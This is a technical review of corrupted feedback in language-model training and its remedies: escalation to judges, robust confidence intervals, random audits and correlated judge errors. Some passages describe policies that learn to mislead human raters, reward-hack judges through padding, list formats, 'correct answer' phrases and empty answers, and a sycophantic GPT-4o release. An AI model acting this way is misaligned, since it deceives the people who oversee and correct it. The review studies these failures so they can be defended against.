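Xu and colleagues trained policies with the router, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 24.5% before training, 28.1% after training without the judge, and 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge. Sending a similar number at random gave 28.5%. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, another instruction-following benchmark, rose from 25.4% without the judge to 26.5% with the router. These gains are small enough that chance could have affected them. Sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 26.5%, lower than using no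 judge at all, and there is no obvious reason why a better judge should do harm. The judge's verdicts affected only the current update. Xu and colleagues suggest adding them to the reward model's training data, so that similar pairs would not need to go to the judge again.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold on u has no direct meaning, so developers have to find a suitable one by trial and error. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) instead choose the threshold so that the verdicts an AI judge keeps will agree with people at a specified rate. They record the judge's verdict and confidence on about 500 human-labelled comparisons. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on cases where its confidence is above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. They keep lowering the threshold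 as long as that limit stays within the target.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the judge keeps 100 cases and disagrees with people on 5 of them. The upper limit on the true disagreement rate, at 90% confidence, is about 9.1%, which is below the 10% allowed, so this threshold passes. At 0.90, the judge keeps 200 cases and disagrees on 16, or 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold stays at 0.95. Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets the target with a probability of at least 90%.

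Cases below the confidence threshold go to a stronger model, which has its own threshold, and the system abstains if the strongest model isn't confident enough. Jung and colleagues tested a sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measuring confidence by how much several simulated annotators agreed. They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement | Cases with a verdict | Splits that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 |
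|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |

When GPT-4 judged every chat comparison, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The method's safety margin also matters. Without it, when GPT-4 was the only judge and the threshold was the lowest one that met the target on the calibration set, about half of the splits missed the target.

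The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. It still held in more than 90% of splits when the calibration and test answers came from different AI models, though this is a milder change than the one training causes. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, who can be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that its similar guarantees do not certify that a judgement is correct.

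Someone still has to deal with the 37% of chat comparisons and 44% of summaries that got no verdict. In another test on chat answers, an average of 81.5% of people sided with the majority on the abstained cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. Because people are more divided on the abstained cases, a single reviewer's answer to one may partly reflect taste.

Later methods have kept the same basic design. *SCOPE* (2026) keeps the error rate among accepted comparisons below a chosen level. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain judge search the web before it abstains and flags the case for human review. Its experiments leave out the human review, so they don't show how much that review would help.

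### Dividing the labels between people and AI

Trusted judgements can also go into the training data. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having GPT-4o label every pair, then fits a reward model to those labels. It ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the recorded winner above the loser. Labels near the top are probably right. Those at the very bottom contradict the reward model so strongly that RLTHF reverses them. People label a batch of the pairs just above these, where the reward model is least certain. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats.

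Human labels on 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Labels on 7% of the pairs in a summary dataset raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' answers with the starting model's.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
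|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The policies trained with RLTHF even beat those trained entirely on human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noise in the human data.

One of the control experiments supports the central claim about outside information. Five rounds on the dialogue data without any new human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. But adding human labels without repeating them or removing dubious AI labels raised accuracy to only 75.8%. A few trusted labels have almost no effect among many suspect ones unless training gives them extra weight.

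RLTHF assumes that most of the initial labels are sound. If saboteurs produced the dominant pattern, the labels that contradicted it most would be the honest ones, and RLTHF would reverse them. People therefore first check a small sample of the labels that the reward model is most confident about, since low agreement would reveal the problem before the first round.

Other work uses trusted labels to guide the cheap ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves similar pairs that people have already labelled and adds them to the AI labeller's prompt as examples. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives an optimal way to split a fixed budget between correct answers from people and cheaper human preferences between AI outputs.

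The benefit of any such division depends on whether people are better than the AI on the cases they receive. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the confidence threshold on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

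A broader test found much less benefit. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets, including tests for deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three raters got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. A perfect router, which always chose a correct answer if either source had one, would have reached 78.0%. But when the best real router was picked for each of 260 configurations, it scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. The researchers had chosen datasets on which AI models did badly, and the raters were online workers, not experts. Even so, the result shows that routing can fail to achieve any of a large potential gain, because the router has to predict which source will be right.

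### When reviewers are wrong

The most direct objection is that trusted reviewers can make the same mistakes as everyone else. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when developers add more checks to solve this. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, two approvals raise the chance to about 99%. Now suppose half of the wrong labels come from a bias that the reviewers share, such as a liking for long answers, and reviewers also approve these 90% of the time. Two approvals then raise the chance to only 88%, and more approvals can't raise it above 89%.

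JABER tracks two explanations for an approval together: the label may be right, or the reviewers may share the bias that produced it. It then chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another check, collect a fresh label, send the case for a final ruling, or leave it unresolved. A fresh label can sometimes distinguish the two explanations when another check can't. In simulations with shared bias, JABER reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked the explanations separately. This improvement is small, and JABER must be given how likely each bias is and how strongly it affects reviewers.

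Training a model can also make its reviewers less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after RLHF, people's error rate in judging a model's answers to questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward model, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The answers had become more convincing but not more accurate. A policy optimised for the true reward misled people far less, so the problem came largely from faults in the reward. Escalation is meant to correct those faults, but a reviewer who was reliable at the start of training may not be reliable by the end.

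Giving reviewers AI assistance can make their errors more like the AI's. When Claude Sonnet showed the raters three possible answers in the test on safety tasks, the share of Claude's mistakes that they corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form of help, in which Gemini split the task into parts, had a similar effect. The fact-checking experiment suggests that it is better to show reviewers only the evidence. Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its conclusions and confidence, but search results and quotations alone helped them and raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience.

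Reviewers also need a reason to check carefully when the assistant is usually right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats label quality as dependent on reviewers' effort and pay. It includes occasional tasks on which the assistant deliberately gives a wrong answer, which can expose reviewers who approve everything.

These results weaken the case for trusting any particular reviewer, but outside review can still be useful. A reviewer only has to be more accurate than the pipeline on the cases it receives and make different mistakes. In the safety tasks, the correlation between people's errors and an AI model's errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of the two AI models, so a person added more new information than a second model did.

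### When reviewers run out of time

Doubtful cases become more common as feedback gets worse, but the number of reviewers usually stays the same. A team that can check 1,200 cases a day can handle 1,000. If an attack or a change in the policy doubles that number to 2,000, the team falls behind by 800 cases a day. A system that worked well under mild contamination can then fail suddenly.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out when to escalate if cases have to wait in a queue. Its rule is to escalate when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 10, each waiting case costs 1 per round, and the reviewers finish a case every two rounds on average. If no further cases are coming, a case with an 11% chance of error is worth escalating when the queue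 is empty, but with 20 cases already waiting, the chance has to exceed 51%. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the AI's answer, however doubtful it is.

The system learns whether an answer was right only if it escalates the case. If the first few reviews make the AI look more reliable than it is at some level of confidence, the system may stop escalating those cases and never detect the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, so it escalates more at first and less as evidence accumulates. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn the AI's accuracy grows roughly as √(KT) over T rounds with K levels of confidence, and that no algorithm can do much better. However, they assume that the experts are always right and that the AI's accuracy at each level stays constant. The second assumption would fail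 if the policy were changing.

Unlike their system, a training pipeline can skip a case when nobody is free to review it. The model then gets less training data but avoids learning from the doubtful judgement. Developers can also use scarce reviews more efficiently by asking about cases that affect many others. In the earlier example from Zeng and Shen, five trusted answers were enough to remove most of the dishonest raters, regardless of how many items needed labels. Correcting those raters' labels one by one would take more work as the dataset grew.

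### When nobody acts on the warning

A correct review has no effect if the people running the pipeline ignore it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented example, although the review took place before release rather than during training. OpenAI had experts try each new model in informal sessions it called "vibe checks". Some testers worried about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

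OpenAI later called its decision to launch the update anyway "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

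The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and user trial over the experts. OpenAI reached similar conclusions. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a qualitative judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and an early trial for volunteers.

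The case shows that reviewers need authority as well as good judgement. In Xu and colleagues' router, the judge's verdict automatically replaces the reward model's, so no one has to decide whether to take it seriously. Giving people the same power would delay some good models because a tester had a vague feeling about them. That may be reasonable, since a delay is usually easier to reverse than a release to hundreds of millions of people.

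The automated results had given OpenAI no reason to regard this update as doubtful. The experts noticed something because they tried every new model, whether or not the measurements looked suspicious. A pipeline that escalates only uncertain cases lacks this check unless it also sends reviewers a random sample of the confident ones.

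## Can a pipeline tell whether its feedback is compromised?

A pipeline can seldom judge the quality of its feedback from the feedback alone. Robust learning only requires a good estimate, which developers can often get without knowing how much of the feedback is bad. Abstention and escalation also require a measure of how reliable the estimate is, which developers usually can't get from suspect feedback. A trusted reviewer can supply that measure if developers pick at least some of the cases for review at random.

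### One set of votes, two explanations

In the earlier example, honest raters preferred response A to response B by 70% to 30%, but compromised raters reduced A's share of the vote to 56%. Honest raters who preferred A by 56% to 44% would produce votes with the same probabilities, so a pipeline can't tell the two situations apart from the votes, however many it collects. The contamination fraction ε is 20% in the first situation and zero in the second. Statisticians say that ε is not identifiable from such data.

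The votes do narrow the possibilities if developers assume a cap, ε, on the fraction of votes that are bad. If A's share of the votes is s, honest support for A lies between (s − ε)/(1 − ε) and s/(1 − ε). If A gets 56% of the votes, a cap of 5% puts honest support between 54% and 59%. With a cap of 20%, the range is 45% to 70%, so developers can no longer tell which response honest raters prefer. The winner becomes uncertain once the cap exceeds 12%.

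*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) uses a similar example to show how this affects confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value in, say, 95% of datasets. Uncontaminated votes that split 90–10 look the same as votes from a unanimous population with 10% contamination. If developers can't rule out either case, a valid interval has to include both 90% and 100%, so it is at least ten percentage points wide however many votes they collect.

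Lopsided votes are much safer. If all 10,000 raters choose A, there can't be many honest supporters of B, because some of them would have voted for it. By Cho and colleagues' formula, honest support for B is at most about 0.15% if fewer than half of the votes are corrupt.

Recording who cast each vote also helps. Suppose each rater judges 20 similar comparisons. If everyone is honest and picks the less popular response 10% of the time, only about 12% of raters will never pick it. If honest raters are unanimous and a tenth of the raters are saboteurs, 90% will never pick it. Cho and colleagues prove that with m votes per rater, the shortest valid interval on clean data shrinks roughly like 1/m at first, and like 1/√m once m is large. But they assume that all honest raters have the same chance of choosing each response. If a tenth of the raters sincerely and consistently preferred the unpopular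 response, their voting records would look the same as the saboteurs'.

### A good estimate without an honest margin of error

Numerical ratings carry more information than votes, since an extreme rating can look suspicious. Developers don't need to know ε to compute the median, but they do need it to put a tight limit on the median's error. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out what not knowing ε costs when honest ratings are normally distributed. If ε is known, the shortest valid interval has a length of order

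1/√n + ε.

If developers know only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The second formula applies even when the data are clean. Its second term then disappears, but its first remains because the interval still has to allow for possible contamination. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many ratings, whereas halving 1/√(log n) requires making log n four times as large, which means going from n ratings to n⁴, or from 1,000 to a trillion.

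The interval uses the tails of the data. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ratings lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. Developers can therefore find the point that 2.3% of ratings fall below, add two standard deviations, and get an estimate of the centre. The same trick works at any distance t, and from the upper end too. (Luo and Gao use about twice the normal share at each distance, to leave room for bad ratings.)

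Bad ratings can drag a low-end estimate down as far as an attacker likes, but they can barely push it up. Luo and Gao prove that the estimate never exceeds the true centre by more than 2/t, except with a small overall probability. Subtracting 2/t therefore gives a valid lower limit for any ε up to the cap. The upper end gives upper limits in the same way, and the method keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. When ε is small, the method can use ratings further out, where 2/t is smaller. But few ratings lie that far out, and the greatest usable distance grows only like √(log n).

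No other method can achieve a better order, because an attacker can hide a shift in the centre. Suppose honest ratings are centred on 0.01 and 5% of the data are bad. The attacker can choose the bad ratings so that the combined data look almost exactly like clean data centred on zero. The match fails only beyond about 5.1 standard deviations above zero, where there are already too many honest ratings and adding more can't fix that. Only about one clean rating in seven million falls there, so someone with 100,000 ratings will almost never see the discrepancy. A valid interval therefore has to contain both centres.

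The theorem describes how the interval's length changes with n, but the constants matter too. The next table gives approximate lengths of 95% intervals, in standard deviations, when the ratings are in fact clean.

| Ratings | Average, assuming clean data | Median, allowing for 5% contamination | Luo and Gao's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
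| 100 million | 0.0004 | 0.13 | 0.7 |

The widths in the third column stop shrinking at about 0.13, while those in the last column keep shrinking. Even so, no developer could collect enough ratings to make this version of the adaptive interval the shorter of the two, though a tighter construction might do better. For now, a developer who trusts the 5% cap should use the median and the cap. A lower cap would shorten that interval much more than additional ratings would.

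### Easier and harder kinds of contamination

The shape of the honest data matters little when ε is known, but when ε is unknown, heavier tails make a shift easier to disguise. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and a small shift in it can be disguised perfectly at every distance from the centre. Even an infinite supply of clean ratings would then leave an interval of fixed length.

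The attacker's powers also matter. Huber's mixture only adds bad data, but an attacker who flips or rewrites a label also removes an honest one. By rewriting 5% of a set of normal ratings, such an attacker can make a centre of 0.125 look like a centre of zero without leaving unusual values in the tails. Luo and Gao show that the interval's width can't shrink to zero in this case either.

Developers can get shorter confidence intervals if they assume the attacker is restricted. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that contamination changes what is being measured, but that every measurement still gets the same normal noise. For example, an unsuitable respondent might slip into an anonymous survey, while trained staff score each answer in the usual way. Under this assumption, the shortest interval on clean data has a length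 of order n^(−1/4), and it can shrink no faster than n^(−1/8) if the noise level is also unknown. Developers have to commit to the assumption in advance, because no interval that is valid against unrestricted contamination can also be this short when the contamination happens to be restricted. The assumption doesn't fit a malicious rater, who types in the final score directly.

In one case, developers lose almost no precision by not knowing ε, the fraction of bad feedback. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study regression, which measures how an outcome changes with some feature. Suppose developers want to know how much ratings rise with a response's accuracy, and some raters enter numbers without reading. Those numbers are equally likely for accurate and inaccurate responses, so they make the relationship harder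 to detect but don't skew it. With n ratings, the confidence interval for the relationship has a length of order 1/(√n × (1 − ε)), the same order as if ε were known. When half the ratings are bad, the interval is only about twice as long as when none are.

Xie and colleagues show that when bad ratings depend on the response, clean data with no relationship can look exactly like data with a slope of 0.07 and 40% contamination. Developers can therefore put a valid margin of error on the damage from inattentive raters, but not on the damage from raters who choose which responses to misrate.

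The next table shows how many more ratings it takes to halve the interval when the data are in fact clean.

| What developers can assume | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| They know ε | 4 times as many |
| Bad ratings don't depend on the response | 4 times as many |
| Every measurement has the same known noise | 16 times as many |
| The same, but the noise level is unknown | At least 256 times as many |
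| Only a 5% cap, with normal ratings | n⁴ instead of n |
| Only a 5% cap, with Laplace ratings or an attacker who rewrites ratings | No number is enough |

Reward models have thousands of features or more, which adds a computational problem. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the normal case to d dimensions, where the interval becomes a region. The region's smallest possible diameter is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), similar to the length in one dimension. Applying the tail method in every direction at once achieves this diameter but takes time exponential in d.

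They also give evidence that this difficulty is unavoidable. Statistical query algorithms use the data only through approximate averages, as many common optimisation methods do. To reach a diameter of about 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either an exponential number of queries or an amount of data that grows like d raised to a multiple of m, so halving the diameter quadruples the exponent. Finding the centre requires neither that many queries nor that much data, since fast algorithms do it with near-optimal accuracy without knowing ε.

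### What this means for abstention and escalation

An abstention rule typically uses a judgement only if it is likely enough to be right. If 56% of 10,000 votes favour A, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 55% to 57%, so a pipeline that uses this interval will train on the label. A pipeline that allows for up to 20% of the votes being compromised can only place A's share of the remaining votes between 45% and 70%, so it skips the pair. The majority is certain to be right only if its share exceeds 50% plus half the assumed cap on contamination, which is 60% here. This threshold depends on an assumption because the cap can't be estimated from the data.

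If developers set the cap too low, the pipeline will learn from wrong labels. If they set it too high, it will skip good labels or send them to reviewers. In a clean dataset where most pairs split about 56 to 44, a 20% cap would send nearly everything to review, and the reviewers would soon fall behind.

An ordinary confidence interval also doesn't show that feedback has got worse. With 10,000 votes, it stays about two percentage points wide even when compromised raters lower A's share from 70% to 56%.

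Robust learning rules often work without an estimate of how much feedback is corrupted, but developers can't use them to find out how much the corruption affected the model. Some of their guarantees also require developers to set an upper limit on corruption, such as the tolerance C̄ for flipped labels in online learning, and developers can't tell from the feedback whether that limit is high enough.

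### When the reward signal is corrupted

The same ambiguity arises when a system learns by acting. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that finds standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward and an observed one, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. The robot sees only the observed reward, but its regret depends on the true one.

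Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 for baking a cake. Both readings may be right, or the sensor may reverse them, so that baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, it earns an average of x per step in the first case and 1 − x in the second, so in at least one case it loses at least half of what it could have earned. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If no form of corruption can be ruled out, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

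Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt, at most two of them are, and high rewards are common. A policy that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can still lose 99% of the available reward. It may settle on a corrupt state that looks best given that evidence, while the other corrupt state has the highest true reward but appears to have a lower one.

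Optimising less hard is a partial remedy. A quantilising policy visits all the states, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If high-reward states are plentiful, most of the candidates are genuine. With the best threshold, the average loss is at most 6% of the maximum reward when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 19% when 1% are, and 53% when 10% are. The loss rises steeply, though without a sudden jump, as the share of corrupt states increases from zero. Choosing the threshold requires an upper bound on the number of corrupt states.

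The deeper remedy is to change where the information comes from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the faulty reading. With decoupled feedback, it can also learn about the shower while it is elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. With q = 3, seven observations are enough, because at least four are right and therefore agree. The average regret of a policy that aims for the true reward then falls towards zero.

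A chatbot answer that is charming enough to distort its own rating is much like the shower, where the robot's feedback is corrupted. Someone who checks the answer's claims against other sources is like the person in the kitchen, who can assess the shower from outside it. But the proof relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the robot is, not on what it asks about. If every observer makes the same mistake about showers, their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Without some limit on corruption, feedback that is all corrupt in a consistent way can't be distinguished from feedback that is all accurate.

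### What a random audit adds

A trusted audit works like an observation from a safe place. After raters submit their labels, developers pick some at random, and a trusted reviewer judges those cases again. For now, we assume that every question has a right answer and that the reviewer always finds it.

If the reviewer checks 300 labels and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 correct labels would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the reviewer finds 30 errors, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 3.4 points either way. For any large dataset, these figures depend on the number of checks and hardly at all on the total number of labels, so 300 checks are about as informative for ten million labels as for ten thousand.

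An audit can therefore supply the cap that the confidence intervals lacked. Luo and Gao show that the extra cost of not knowing ε disappears once developers can cap it at about 1/√n. With 10,000 ratings, that is 1%, which is what 300 checks without an error provide. With a million ratings, it is 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 checks. For the 10,000 ratings in the earlier table, lowering the cap from 5% to 1% shortens the median's interval from about 0.18 to 0.07 standard deviations. (The audit's own 5% chance of being wrong adds to the interval's.)

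Developers have to choose the labels they audit at random, because checking only doubtful cases reveals little about labels that are wrong but don't look doubtful. Raters also mustn't know which labels the reviewer will see, or a dishonest rater could label only those honestly. An audit's results apply only to the period it samples, so developers have to repeat it as the policy and the pool of raters change.

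Even a well-run audit can miss rare but effective attacks. In the earlier bandit example, about 155 altered rewards in a million were enough to make the algorithm permanently drop the better option. An audit of 300 randomly chosen rewards would have only about a 5% chance of including an altered one, and raising that chance to 95% would take over 19,000 checks. An audit is much better at measuring the corrupted fraction ε than at detecting an attack with a small, well-targeted corruption budget C.

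### Why disagreement is not proof

Most preference questions don't have one right answer. In the project on summaries, two raters agreed only 72% of the time, so a reviewer much like them would dispute about 84 of 300 honest labels. A pipeline that counted every dispute as an error would estimate that 28% of the labels were compromised when none were.

Developers can correct for this if they know how often honest people disagree. Suppose a reviewer disputes 28% of honest labels and 72% of saboteurs' labels, because saboteurs report the opposite of what they think. If ε is the share of labels that come from saboteurs, the reviewer disputes 28% + 44% × ε of all labels, or about 37% when ε is 20%. But with 300 checks, the margin of error on the estimate of ε is about 12 points either way, compared with 3.4 points for clear errors at a 10% rate. Reducing the margin to 3.4 points would take about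 4,000 checks.

The estimate also depends heavily on the baseline rate of honest disagreement. If that rate were 33%, the same 37% would imply only about 11% contamination. Developers could measure the baseline by having trusted reviewers judge the same cases independently, though reviewers who share a background may agree more often than honest raters do.

Several trusted judgements on one pair can distinguish between the two explanations of the 56% vote. If 100 trusted reviewers vote and 70 choose A, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which excludes 56%. This assumes that the reviewers and the honest raters have similar tastes, and 100 reviews is a lot for one pair. Asking a reviewer to explain each dispute would often take less work, since discussion settled most of the disagreements among the researchers on the summary project.

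Developers can check raters by mixing planted questions, which have known answers, into their normal work. They can use one trusted answer to test thousands of raters. Someone who guesses on ten two-way questions gets at least nine right about 1% of the time, while a careful rater with 95% accuracy does so about 91% of the time. A short test can therefore identify most people who click at random, and comparing results from month to month can show whether raters are becoming less careful.

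A saboteur with a narrow aim can pass checks that use planted questions with known answers. Someone paid to favour one company's products can answer honestly about arithmetic and geography, then lie whenever the company comes up. Planted questions about the company would catch this only if they had clear answers and the saboteur didn't recognise them as tests. Planted questions also tend to be easier than real comparisons, because developers need to be sure of the answers, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a rater judges close calls. If the developers share a mistaken belief with their raters, the answer key will contain it too, and any raters who answer correctly will be marked wrong.

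## Errors that raters share or that concentrate on a few questions

Most guarantees for training on bad feedback assume that the honest majority is right and that the share of bad labels, ε, measures how much harm they can do. The first assumption fails if nearly all raters make the same mistake, even when ε is zero. The second fails when false labels are concentrated on one subject, because a few of them can determine everything a model learns about that subject while ε stays tiny.

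### How much ten judges are worth

Suppose k judges, who may be raters or reward models, score the same response. Each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is then ks² + k(k − 1)ρs², with one term for the judges and one for the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Suppose each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. Each error then has a part common to all the judges, with variance ρs², and an individual part. Averaging cancels only the individual parts. With ten judges and ρ = 0, the variance of the average error is 0.1s², so the typical error is about 32% of a single judge's. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55s², and the typical error is still 74% of a single judge's. Ten such judges are about as accurate as 1.8 independent ones,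 and an unlimited number would be only as accurate as two.

The measured correlation between AI judges' errors is not far below 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a test of preferences between responses, the correlation was 0.44, and the panel was less accurate than the best single judge (92.7% versus 95.5%).

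Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, except for one unstable method that closed more of it on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. Panels of people did better, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones.

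Better models may still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. The overlap can be even larger on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

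### Reward models with the same blind spots

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found this limit in reward models. The study used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when the five were built from the same language model, and 90% when each was built from a separate language model trained from a different random starting point. The additional gain therefore came from differences that existed before the reward models were trained on preference labels.

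Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to responses far from the labelled ones, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

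*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on an ensemble's scores alone, including their spread, can reveal an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge scores padded answers two points too high. The scores would be the same if padded answers really were two points better and every judge were right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

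Judges can even disagree less as the danger from correlated errors rises. If no judge is consistently more generous than another, the expected variance among their scores is s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. The next table gives the figures for ten judges, as multiples of s².

| Correlation of errors | Variance among the judges' scores | Error variance of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
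| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

An ensemble penalty lowers the score where reward models disagree. It would be largest in the first row, where the average is most reliable, and almost zero in the last row, although the average there is hardly better than a single judge.

### Why training makes shared errors worse

An average error of moderate size might be tolerable if responses arrived at random, but training selects for high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest kind of selection, where a system writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the error variance of that average and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

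√(2v ln K)

on average, apart from any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. With 32 responses, ten judges and s = 1, the limit is 0.83 points for independent errors and 1.95 points at ρ = 0.5. With 1,024 responses, the second figure rises to 2.8. More search therefore steadily increases the overstatement, though slowly. Training a policy can be worse than this, because the policy changes in response to earlier scores, and the formula then holds only if the errors stay equally well behaved on the responses it moves towards.

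Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran such a training process past the point where it stopped helping. A small language model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and an evaluator that didn't know the answers estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The model's reward was the logarithm of that probability. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers. With longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

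They then averaged the rewards from the model itself and three other evaluators from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the average reward rose. The policy had again found formulaic arguments, this time ones that most of the evaluators accepted.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests why a panel can steer a policy towards common errors. The researchers trained a policy against AI judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket, as correct. Beforehand, they made the policy produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates. For each kind, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy first exploited the kind with the highest product in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, but first exploited the kind the judge accepted most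 often in only six of them.

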